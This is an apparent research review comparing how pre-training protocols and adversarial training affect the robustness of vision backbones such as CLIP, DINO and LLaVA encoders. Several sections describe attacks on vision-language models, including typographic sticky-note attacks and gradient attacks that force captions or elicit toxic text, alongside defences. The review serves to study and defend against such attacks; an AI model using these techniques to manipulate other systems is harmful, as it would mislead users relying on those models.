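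CLIP's advantage in reading text carried over when Liu and colleagues connected each backbone to the same language model and trained the combination to answer questions about images. The CLIP version scored 47.5% on questions that required reading text, and the DINO version scored 40.0%. The two scored nearly the same on other types of question. With a different language model, CLIP's lead in reading shrank to 3.8 points, and CLIP gained a similar lead on general questions.

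The study leaves much about robustness untested. It includes no corruptions, renditions, sketches or adversarial attacks, and it omits ObjectNet. It also tests CLIP only with a trained linear layer, although CLIP is most robust to natural shifts when it classifies zero-shot. Liu and colleagues attribute robustness to the scale of the training data, but they did not vary that scale. The narrower finding is still valuable. With the same images and architecture, captions changed which details the features preserve, especially written words, without reducing the loss on ImageNet-V2.

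### Misleading words in the image

A network that recognises written words can be misled by them. In a typographic attack, someone places a misleading word in the scene, such as a note with "taxi" written on it next to a clock. Unlike PGD, the attack doesn't need the network's gradients, and people can easily see the change. *Dyslexify* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, credits the attack to Goh and colleagues (2021) and attributes CLIP's weakness to its reliance on text during training.

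Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes with an object and a handwritten word on a sticky note. A second version of each photograph has the word covered, so that any change in accuracy comes from the writing. The models had to choose between a description naming the object and one naming the written word. Most models were right almost every time when the words were covered, but accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 vision-language models when the words were visible.

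The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99% to 40% under attack, so it predicted the written word more often than the object. A ViT-L/14 trained on a different collection of image-text pairs fell only to 75%. Westerhoff and colleagues compare ten training sets for the ViT-B/16, and accuracy under attack ranges from 68% to 92%. The number of pairs had little influence. A ViT-B/16 trained on 400 million LAION pairs and one trained on 2 billion both scored 69%.

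Captions that repeat visible words are the most likely reason. For *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on almost 2 billion LAION images and found writing in 55% of them. For about 60% of those images, the caption repeated at least one of the words. Book covers, posters and advertisements are typical examples. CLIP's loss rewards a network for picking the right caption out of thousands, and for such images the network can do this by reading a word or two, without recognising anything else in the picture.

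The way people filter web data can strengthen this effect. LAION kept only image-text pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.28 from OpenAI's CLIP. When Lin and colleagues erased the writing from images and filled the gaps, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas of similar shape at random positions lowered it only to 0.326. A filter based on CLIP scores therefore favours images whose captions repeat the text in them, and this bias carries over into the training data of later models.

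The results for the ViT-B/16 fit this account. Networks trained on CommonPool, a pool of web images with captions, scored 89% to 92% under attack when their training data were selected without CLIP scores, and 71% to 80% when CLIP scores were used. But filtering with CLIP scores often produces generally more capable models, and a network that has not learned to read cannot be misled by writing, so the lower scores may partly reflect greater skill.

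Lin and colleagues also tested the cause directly by training CLIP models on subsets of LAION that differed in how much the captions repeated words visible in the images. Models trained on captions that repeat these words became good at spotting text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. The weakness thus depends on the data as well as on language supervision, because the choice of image-text pairs determines how much reading the text in an image helps a model match it to its caption.

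The evidence on OpenAI's models is less consistent. Lin and colleagues rendered words on blank backgrounds and found that a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B responded more strongly to the text than OpenAI's did. On the sticky-note photographs, three of OpenAI's models scored 34% to 40%, worse than the 62% to 75% for four ViTs trained on LAION-2B. The two tests measure different things, since a model can match a lone word well and still give more weight to the object when both are present.

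No study described here attacked CLIP and DINO backbones trained on the same images. The letter experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that DINO would be less sensitive to written words, but it did not measure classification errors. A fair test would train the same kind of output layer on both backbones and then add misleading words to the test images.

The components attached to a backbone also affect the result. Westerhoff and colleagues tested several LLaVA models, which pass features from the same OpenAI image encoder to language models of different sizes. With the sticky notes visible, the version with a 13-billion-parameter language model scored 58%, and the one with 34 billion scored 85%. The encoder's features must still contain information about the object, even when its zero-shot classifier predicts the word on the note.

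Some recent defences use this fact without changing how the backbone is trained. *Dyslexify* describes a way to find the components of a CLIP model that respond to written text and suppress them when the model is in use, without fine-tuning. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tests a similar idea on more varied writing, including neon signs, billboards and engraved metal plates. Because suppressing these components could also harm ordinary recognition, it measures both accuracy on regular images and resistance to the attack.

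## The view that only adversarial training protects against attacks

Pre-training protocols lead to clearly different results on sketches, corrupted photographs and weak attacks. Under strong attacks most of these differences vanish, because every ordinary backbone fails. In the earlier comparison of self-supervised methods, PGD with a bound of only 1/255 reduced the accuracy of all eight ResNet-50s almost to zero. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks with a bound of 2/255 reduced the average accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 on 11 classification datasets from 76.4% to 0.0%. In *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), attacks with a bound of 3/255 reduced a small DINOv2 backbone's classification accuracy on Pascal VOC from 94.9% to 0%, and its segmentation score on the same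 images from 79% to 11%.

If supervised, self-supervised and multimodal backbones all end up with accuracy near zero under attack, the choice between them matters little against a determined attacker. On this view, only training on attacked images helps. It remains open whether such training is needed during pre-training or only when a user adapts the backbone to a task.

### Training on attacked images

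Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most harmful version of each image that the attacker may choose:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon,p)} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x'), y)\right].$$

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. For each batch, PGD perturbs the images in a fixed number of steps, often ten, and one ordinary training step then updates the weights on the perturbed images. PGD then attacks the next batch using the new weights. With ten attack steps, training takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary training.

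This loss contains only attacked images, so accuracy on unmodified images tends to suffer. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019, has a separate term for each goal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the attack leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged and grows the more the attack changes them. $\beta$ balances the two terms.

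Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.1 on the attacked one. The classic adversarial loss is 2.30. With $\beta = 1$, the TRADES loss is 0.11 for the original image plus 1.76 for the change in prediction, or about 1.86. A less confident network that gives the correct class 0.6 on both images has a loss of 0.51 under both methods. The second term of TRADES does not contain the label, so it penalises any change in the prediction, even if the prediction on the original image was wrong.

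### What adversarial training changes

Hesse and colleagues compared 11 adversarially trained checkpoints with supervised checkpoints of the same or nearly the same architecture. As before, each estimate in the table is the average relative accuracy multiplied by the average reference accuracy.

| Average over 11 pairs | Supervised | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
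| Relative accuracy under FGSM and PGD | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Relative accuracy under corruption | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Relative accuracy under domain change | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under FGSM and PGD (estimate) | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy under corruption (estimate) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy under domain change (estimate) | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Adversarial training roughly quadruples accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by 8 points. It does not make a network more robust in general. The small differences in relative accuracy under corruption and domain change are not statistically significant. Because adversarially trained networks start from a lower reference accuracy, they probably make more mistakes on corrupted images than ordinary networks do.

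The adversarially trained networks have a shape bias of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for the vision-language models in the same survey. Yet they keep only 63% of their accuracy under domain change, while the vision-language models keep all of theirs. Relying on shape is therefore not enough to make a network good at recognizing sketches and renditions, which fits the evidence that much of CLIP's skill at this comes from its training images.

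### Do differences between ordinary backbones survive stronger attacks?

Hesse and colleagues repeated their attack comparisons with AutoAttack. The table shows the relative accuracy of several groups of checkpoints, each next to its matched comparison group. "Semi-supervised" means training on labelled and unlabelled images together. A1 is a supervised recipe that trains for 600 epochs with modern augmentation.

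| Comparison | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised / self-supervised, fully fine-tuned | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
| Supervised / self-supervised, linear probe | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Supervised / semi-supervised | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| Transformers, ImageNet-1k / ImageNet-21k | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.09 / 0.05 |
| Supervised / vision-language | 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.01 |
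| Supervised / A1 recipe | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Supervised / adversarially trained | 0.12 / 0.52 | 0.04 / 0.68 |

Semi-supervised backbones and fine-tuned self-supervised backbones lose their advantage under AutoAttack. Vision-language models still do worse than supervised ones, and transformers trained on ImageNet-21k still do worse than those trained on ImageNet-1k. These differences matter little in practice, because a network that keeps 9% of its accuracy is hardly safer than one that keeps 1%.

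The A1 training recipe shows how weak attacks can overstate robustness. Its networks look almost as robust as adversarially trained ones under FGSM and PGD, but keep only 5% of their accuracy under AutoAttack. The recipe probably leaves the network with gradients that are a poor guide for FGSM and PGD, a problem that AutoAttack's different loss function and gradient-free search would get around. Hesse and colleagues suggest instead that the longer training moves images further from the class boundaries, but if that were the main reason, much more of the advantage should have survived under AutoAttack.

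Adversarially trained networks score higher under AutoAttack than under the two simpler attacks. AutoAttack is stronger at any given bound, so it was probably run with a different bound from the other two. Only scores in the same column can be safely compared.

Hesse and colleagues nevertheless prefer FGSM and PGD for their main survey, because AutoAttack leaves the models with too little accuracy to compare. AutoAttack lowers mean relative accuracy across the survey from 0.20 to 0.04, leaving out the top and bottom 10% of models. The two tests also rank the models differently, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The right attack strength depends on the purpose. An attack of intermediate strength can show how a protocol shaped a backbone's features, as with the ResNet-50s under PGD at 0.25/255. For someone who expects an actual attacker, only the strongest practical attack matters, and under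 that attack the gap between ordinary and adversarial training is far larger than any gap between ordinary protocols.

### Forty backbones fine-tuned against attacks

Users can also start with an ordinary backbone and apply adversarial training only when they adapt it to their own task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests this approach on 40 backbones with 5 to 90 million parameters. The researchers adapted each one with both classic adversarial training and TRADES ($\beta = 1$), in three ways: 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, and 50 epochs of linear probing. All training attacks used ten-step PGD with an adaptive step size and an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 4/255.

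The six datasets are small, with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images. Five contain everyday photographs: general objects, aircraft, flowers, pets and cars. The sixth contains satellite images of land use. With 40 backbones, two losses, three adaptation methods and six datasets, there were 1,440 fine-tuned classifiers. The researchers measured the accuracy of each under five conditions, which gives 7,200 measurements:

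- unmodified images
- common corruptions at the middle of five severity levels
- $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a bound of 4/255
- $\ell_2$ attacks with a bound of 2.0
- $\ell_1$ attacks with a bound of 75

An input image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker can switch 75 of them from one extreme to the other under the $\ell_1$ bound, and four under the $\ell_2$ bound. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, both bounds permit a smaller change to each value than the training attack did. These tests therefore add difficulty mainly by allowing changes concentrated in a few places.

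The $\ell_\infty$ attacks are not really unseen during training, although the paper describes all five conditions that way. They have the same bound as the training attacks, and two of AutoAttack's four components are versions of the method used for those attacks. The tests may also be milder than standard AutoAttack, because they appear to rotate through the four components, applying one to each image instead of all four.

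The main ranking uses the Borda score. For each of the 30 combinations of dataset and condition, it ranks all 80 pairs of backbone and loss and gives each pair points for every pair ranked below it. The table shows the top three for each adaptation method, with the average accuracy over the 30 combinations in brackets.

| Adaptation | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | ConvNeXt-B, supervised on ImageNet-22k, TRADES (66%) | CoAtNet-2, multistep, TRADES (62%) | CoAtNet-2, supervised on ImageNet-12k, TRADES (63%) |
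| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | ConvNeXt-T, robust, TRADES (20%) | ResNet-50, robust, classic (22%) | ConvNeXt-T, robust, classic (26%) |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | DeiT-S, robust, classic (30%) | DeiT-S, robust, TRADES (23%) | ConvNeXt-T, robust, TRADES (25%) |

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best backbone with robust pre-training, a ConvNeXt-B, ranks ninth, with an average accuracy of 55%. The eight backbones above it had ordinary pre-training. Ordinary pre-training followed by enough adversarial fine-tuning can therefore produce a more robust classifier than robust pre-training does, which is strong evidence that the backbone itself doesn't need adversarial pre-training.

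The Borda score rewards some useless classifiers, so the ranking overstates the paper's case that robust pre-training is the clear winner when fine-tuning is limited. In the linear-probing ranking, an EfficientNet-B0 comes tenth of 80 with an average accuracy of 1.8%, which is what random guessing would achieve on these datasets. A classifier that gives every image the same label has chance-level accuracy that no attack can lower, while the accuracy of a good classifier on a fragile backbone can fall to zero under attack.

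The ranking by average accuracy is less one-sided. A robust backbone still comes first under both limited methods, but a multistep Swin-B, a type of transformer, comes second after 5 epochs with 24%. Under linear probing, a self-supervised EVA-02-B and the same Swin-B come second and third, both with 27%. These results are all far below the 66% reached with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning.

### Which protocol is the best starting point?

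*A Guide to Robust Generalization* lists among its main findings that supervised pre-training gives the best results with enough compute. This finding is about the best-performing checkpoint. On average across checkpoints, the paper reports that multimodal pre-training does best, followed by fusion pre-training.

Half of the 40 backbones are supervised, so a supervised backbone would rank first half the time even if the protocol made no difference. Each of the other categories has only two to six backbones. The full results give the following averages over both losses after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning.

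| Pre-training | All backbones | Large backbones only |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | 49% | 49% |
| Multistep | 43% | 48% |
| Robust | 40% | 40% |
| Fusion | 38% | 38% |
| Supervised | 35% | 47% |
| Self-supervised | 33% | 36% |

Fusion ranks second only if we exclude the runs with classic adversarial training. Supervised pre-training ranks fifth of six overall, mainly because all seven small backbones had supervised pre-training. Among backbones with 80 to 90 million parameters, multimodal, multistep and supervised pre-training are within 3 points of each other, so we cannot determine the best protocol from the averages.

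The order also depends heavily on the architecture. The next table shows the average accuracy of the two architectures available under six protocols each, after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES.

| Pre-training | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-22k | 66% | 31% |
| Multimodal, LAION-2B | 65% | 43% |
| Multistep | 57% | 26% |
| Robust, ImageNet-1k | 55% | 31% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 55% | 42% |
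| Fusion | 49% | 51% |

Few effects of pre-training seem to hold for both the ConvNeXt and the ViT. Fusion is the worst choice for the ConvNeXt but the best for the ViT. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k raises the ConvNeXt's accuracy by 11 points and lowers the ViT's by the same amount. Two self-supervised versions of the ViT-B, MAE and DINO, reach 36% and 18% accuracy.

Hua, Gu and colleagues had compared starting points for adversarial fine-tuning a year earlier, in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2024). According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, they found that supervised and robust pre-training often beat multimodal pre-training, and that robust pre-training helps with linear probing. But their multimodal backbones were all attention-based. The later benchmark includes a multimodal ConvNeXt-B, which has the second-highest average accuracy, at 65%.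 The older result may therefore apply more to multimodal transformers than to multimodal pre-training in general.

The benchmark also compares the gain from medium-sized to large backbones, measured as the difference between their average Borda scores divided by the mean of the two. The gain is 12% for robust pre-training, 43% for supervised, 44% for multistep and 80% for self-supervised. The 80% figure depends on counting DINO's ViT-B as medium-sized, although the paper lists it as large. If we count it as large, the gain falls to about 43%, in line with supervised and multistep pre-training.

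The small gain for robust pre-training is weak evidence of a general rule, because only two of these backbones are large. Averaged over both losses, the robust ConvNeXt improves from 42% to 51% between its tiny and base sizes. The robust ViT-B alone is enough to produce the apparent limit, since it reaches only 28%, compared with 41% for the smaller DeiT-S.

The choice of loss had a more consistent effect. TRADES did better than classic adversarial training overall, especially for large backbones. It raised the average accuracy of the winning ConvNeXt-B from 53% to 66%. For attention-based backbones, however, the two losses gave similar average scores.

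The paper also recommends that users with a robust backbone fine-tune it with a different loss from the one used in pre-training, because doing so gave the best result on five of six datasets. But all five robust backbones were pre-trained with classic adversarial training, so switching losses always meant switching to TRADES. TRADES also helps other backbones, so the gain may come from TRADES itself rather than from the switch. The result could also be chance, since TRADES would win on at least five of six datasets about 11% of the time if both losses were equally good.

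### Does the pre-training need to be adversarial?

The robust backbones in this benchmark were trained only on ImageNet-1k, while the winner was trained on the much larger ImageNet-22k. A fairer comparison is between robust and supervised versions of the same architecture, both trained only on ImageNet-1k. This is possible for five architectures. The table gives their average accuracy over both losses, with the robust version first and the supervised second.

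| Architecture | Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36% / 28% | 18% / 8% | 19% / 11% |
| DeiT-S | 41% / 25% | 8% / 16% | 27% / 8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 42% / 50% | 23% / 11% | 23% / 11% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 51% / 51% | 7% / 16% | 10% / 14% |
| ViT-B | 28% / 40% | 7% / 11% | 5% / 12% |
| Average | 40% / 39% | 13% / 12% | 17% / 11% |

With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the two kinds of pre-training are about equal on average, although robust pre-training leads by about 15 points for the DeiT-S and trails by more than 10 for the ViT-B. Robust pre-training has a clear average advantage only under linear probing, where the backbone cannot change, and even then it helps the three medium-sized networks but not the two large ones. Large networks got fewer tuning trials because the tuning budget was fixed, which could explain part of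 this pattern. The training recipes within a pair also differ. For example, the supervised ResNet-50 was trained with the A1 recipe.

An older and smaller experiment separates the two stages more cleanly. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combined ordinary and adversarial self-supervised pre-training with ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning, all on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. The three pre-training tasks, which predate most contrastive methods, were finding the patch missing from an image, telling how far an image had been rotated, and putting shuffled patches back in order. Fine-tuning kept the first three blocks of the pre-trained network and started the rest from random weights. The table gives the range over the three tasks under 20 steps of PGD with a bound of 8/255.

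| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, all weights | 47.2% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, all weights | 50.4% to 51.0% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, all weights | 49.6% to 51.1% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, pre-trained blocks frozen | 32.6% to 45.1% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, pre-trained blocks frozen | 2.7% to 18.2% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, all weights | 0% |

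Chen and colleagues report a gain of 3.8 points from adversarial pre-training over a network without pre-training, but ordinary pre-training brought almost the same gain. They also credit adversarial pre-training with faster fine-tuning, which took about 48 epochs instead of 99, but ordinary pre-training reduced it to about 50. Adversarial fine-tuning of all weights was decisive for robustness, and ordinary fine-tuning of all weights destroyed any robustness gained in pre-training.

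Both studies suggest that adversarial pre-training is unnecessary for users who can train the whole network adversarially. It is more useful when the backbone must stay frozen, as is common in vision-language systems, where many developers attach an existing image encoder to a language model.

### Robust CLIP encoders

Several methods make CLIP's image encoder robust by a short round of adversarial fine-tuning. They differ in the target that attacked images should match. TeCoA uses class names. FARE uses the features that the original encoder $g_0$ gives the unmodified image, and so needs neither labels nor captions:

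$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon,\infty)} \|g_\theta(x') - g_0(x)\|_2^2\right].$$

Wang and colleagues add a second term to a loss of this kind. The new term pulls the features of an attacked image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They trained a ViT-L/14 with this combination, called DAFT, and with each of the older methods, using the same captioned photographs from COCO and a bound of 4/255. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets under the two PGD variants from AutoAttack.

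| Image encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

With the images and architecture held fixed, the choice of training objective changes accuracy under the weaker attack (2/255) by up to 12 points. This gain comes mostly from higher accuracy on unmodified images, since TeCoA, FARE and DAFT keep similar shares of that accuracy under attack (67%, 65% and 68%). CLIP loses much of what it learned in pre-training when it is trained on COCO's few class names, and keeps more of it when trained to match its original features. All three methods still lower accuracy on unmodified images by at least 18 points.

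These encoders also protect systems built on them. Wang and colleagues used them in the vision-language model LLaVA and scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. Under attack at 4/255, the average score was 3.1 with the original encoder, 30.6 with FARE and 32.7 with DAFT. Without an attack, the average was 102.4 with the original encoder and about 80 with the other two.

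More extensive adversarial training gives better results. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested encoders from AdvXL, a project that applied adversarial training to CLIP-style pre-training on web-scale image-text data. AdvXL-CLIP-L had only this pre-training, while AdvXL-G is a larger encoder that was also adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows LLaVA's average captioning scores and question-answering accuracy on images with these encoders, without an attack and under a strong multi-stage attack at 8/255.

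| Image encoder | Captions | Captions, attacked | Answers | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXL-CLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXL-CLIP-L has the same architecture as the original CLIP encoder and loses only a few points of accuracy on unmodified images, so the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is much smaller than in the matched comparison by Hesse and colleagues. Models built on this encoder also resisted attacks designed to force a particular caption, and they produced less toxic text when harmful requests came with attacked images.

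Malik and colleagues conclude that robust encoders need large-scale adversarial training on images and text together, and that scale without text is not enough. Their experiment cannot establish the second claim, because the encoder trained without text, a ViT-B/16, is also smaller and was trained only on ImageNet. Testing the claim would require an encoder adversarially trained on a web-scale set of images alone. The comparison with FARE has a similar problem, because FARE is designed to replace CLIP's encoder directly, while Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA anew around the AdvXL encoders.

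Malik and colleagues also applied adversarial training to LLaVA itself. With the original CLIP encoder, this lowered the caption score on unmodified images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the scores for both captions and answers under attack at zero. With AdvXL-CLIP-L, it raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and answer accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. They infer that robust visual features are a prerequisite for adversarial training.

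This view is too broad. By default, Malik and colleagues' procedure updates the language model and the connecting layer but not the image encoder, so a fragile encoder stays fragile. In the 40-backbone benchmark, where adversarial fine-tuning could change the whole network, ordinary backbones did very well. But when Malik and colleagues let the robust encoder change, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, so updating an encoder in such a system can also damage it.

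### Defences that leave the encoder unchanged

Some defences try to destroy the attacker's changes by altering the image before it reaches the network. If they worked against strong attacks, adversarial training would not be the only protection. Belousov and colleagues use Floyd-Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique. It rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, so that average colours stay roughly right. A blur can then smooth out the resulting pattern of dots.

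They tested it on a frozen DINOv2 backbone with attacks at 3/255. They used PGD and the structure invariant attack (SIA). SIA finds perturbations that survive processing by applying random changes, such as rotation and noise, to parts of the image during the attack. The table gives classification accuracy on Pascal VOC.

| Processing before the backbone | No attack | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
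| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| Dithering with three levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| Dithering with three levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

Dithering and blur restore most of the accuracy lost to attacks, but they lower accuracy on unmodified images by 4 points, far less than adversarial training usually does. Blur alone does almost as well against PGD, so dithering helps mainly against SIA.

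However, an attacker who computes the perturbation for the undefended network does not account for dithering. Belousov and colleagues also tested attackers who do. Rounding has no useful gradient, so these attackers round the image during the attack but compute the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. Belousov and colleagues report that the defence still worked, but an attacker with a better approximation might do more damage.

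Malik and colleagues found a similar effect with random noise. Adding noise to the image raised the scores under attack of LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder from near zero to about the level of robust models, partly because the noise undid some of the attack's effect on CLIP's features. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the attacked and original images' features rose from 0.53 to 0.71. For their adversarially trained model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise. The noise still protected the model when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies of the image, but not when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

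## What remains of pre-training after fine-tuning

A backbone's robustness benefits a user only if it survives adaptation to a new task. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the network trains on the user's own images last. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training helps a fine-tuned model with out-of-support shifts, where the test images are unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but not with in-support shifts, where the model fails because of biases in that data.

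### Weights that fine-tuning leaves alone

Their argument starts from logistic regression. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. Fine-tuning starts from weights $w_{\mathrm{init}}$, which are either random or the result of pre-training, and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{ref}}(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\bigl(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\bigr).$$

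The theorem makes two assumptions about the fine-tuning data. The inputs lie in a subspace $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with fewer than $d$ dimensions, which means that the data lack variation in some directions. The loss also has a minimum, which rules out data that a linear model can separate perfectly, because the weights would then grow forever. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent converges to

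$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\mathrm{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\mathrm{init}}.$$

The term $w^*_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the only minimum of the loss within $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and it depends on the fine-tuning data alone. The other term is the part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to every fine-tuning input. It survives because of the form of the gradient:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{ref}}(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{y\,w^\top x}}.$$

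Each fine-tuning step adds a weighted sum of the inputs to the weights, so no step can move the weights in a direction perpendicular to all the inputs.

An invented example with two weights shows what this means for a classifier of cats ($y = +1$) and dogs ($y = -1$). Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for indoor photographs and $-1$ for outdoor ones. Let $x_2$ be a cue that appears only at night, such as the way an animal's eyes reflect a flash. It is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs at night, and 0 by day. All the fine-tuning photographs are from daytime, and in three out of four the cat is indoors or the dog outdoors. For every four photographs the loss is

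$$3\log(1+e^{-w_1}) + \log(1+e^{w_1}),$$

which is lowest at $w_1 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Suppose pre-training produced a model that ignores the background and uses the night cue, with weights $(0, 2)$. Fine-tuning takes it to $(1.10, 2)$. A model that starts at $(0, 0)$ ends at $(1.10, 0)$.

Both models now classify daytime photographs by their background, and both are right 75% of the time. If only one animal in four is in its usual setting, the accuracy of both falls to 25%. One of them ignored the background after pre-training, but fine-tuning erased that. At night, the pre-trained model's score is $1.10\,x_1 + 2\,x_2$, in which the night cue always outweighs the background, so the model is right every time, while the other model still relies on the background.

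The surviving weights can also do harm. If pre-training had left a weight of $-2$ on the night cue, the model would be wrong on every night photograph. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a real network that remained highly sensitive to tennis balls after being pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, and a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

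### Tests on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 published models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that were pre-trained and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, to see whether deep networks behave similarly. The 55 include supervised and CLIP models, the largest of which has 1 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. None of the pre-trained models had an effective robustness above 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, but some had a substantial advantage on ImageNet-Sketch.

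They also constructed four shifts by modifying ImageNet. They compared two pre-trained ViT-B/32s, one from CLIP and one from a supervised recipe called AugReg, with a baseline ViT-B/32 trained from scratch and measured at different epochs.

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Effective robustness from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint (in-support) | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tints | Close to zero |
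| Class frequency (in-support) | 500 of the classes supply 20% of the images | The same classes supply 80% | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint (out-of-support) | No tint | Random tints | Substantial |
| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The boundary between the two types of shift is not sharp. When 90% of the fine-tuning images had the tint of their class, pre-training helped somewhat. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that random tints were so rare that the shift was almost out-of-support, and that a pre-trained model learns more from a few exceptions.

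For natural shifts, a classifier trained to tell ImageNet images from those of a shifted set divided the shifted images into familiar ones, which could pass for ImageNet images, and unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones, even after an adjustment for difficulty. However, only 162 of the almost 51,000 sketches were familiar.

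ImageNet-V2 fits the pattern less well. The classifier marked 8,080 of its 10,000 photographs as unfamiliar, yet pre-training hardly helped on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think ImageNet-V2 is difficult because it contains harder examples, not because its images look different. A shift can therefore count as out-of-support even if pre-training doesn't help with it.

"Out-of-support" here refers only to the fine-tuning data. Sketches are out-of-support for a network fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs, but a CLIP backbone may have been pre-trained on millions of them. Its apparent extrapolation may reflect what it learned in pre-training, which fits the evidence that CLIP's success with sketches comes mostly from sketches in its training data.

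### Correcting the fine-tuning data

If pre-training cannot fix a bias in the fine-tuning data, users need another remedy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pre-training with one such remedy on satellite images, where models trained on images from 2002 to 2012 had to classify images from 2016 and 2017. Accuracy also varied between regions of the world, and they scored each model by its accuracy in its worst region. They fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 and then retrained its last layer with equal weight on each region, a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). Pre-training and reweighting each raised effective robustness, and combining them raised it most. The two methods also corrected errors on largely different images, which supports the claim that they address different problems.

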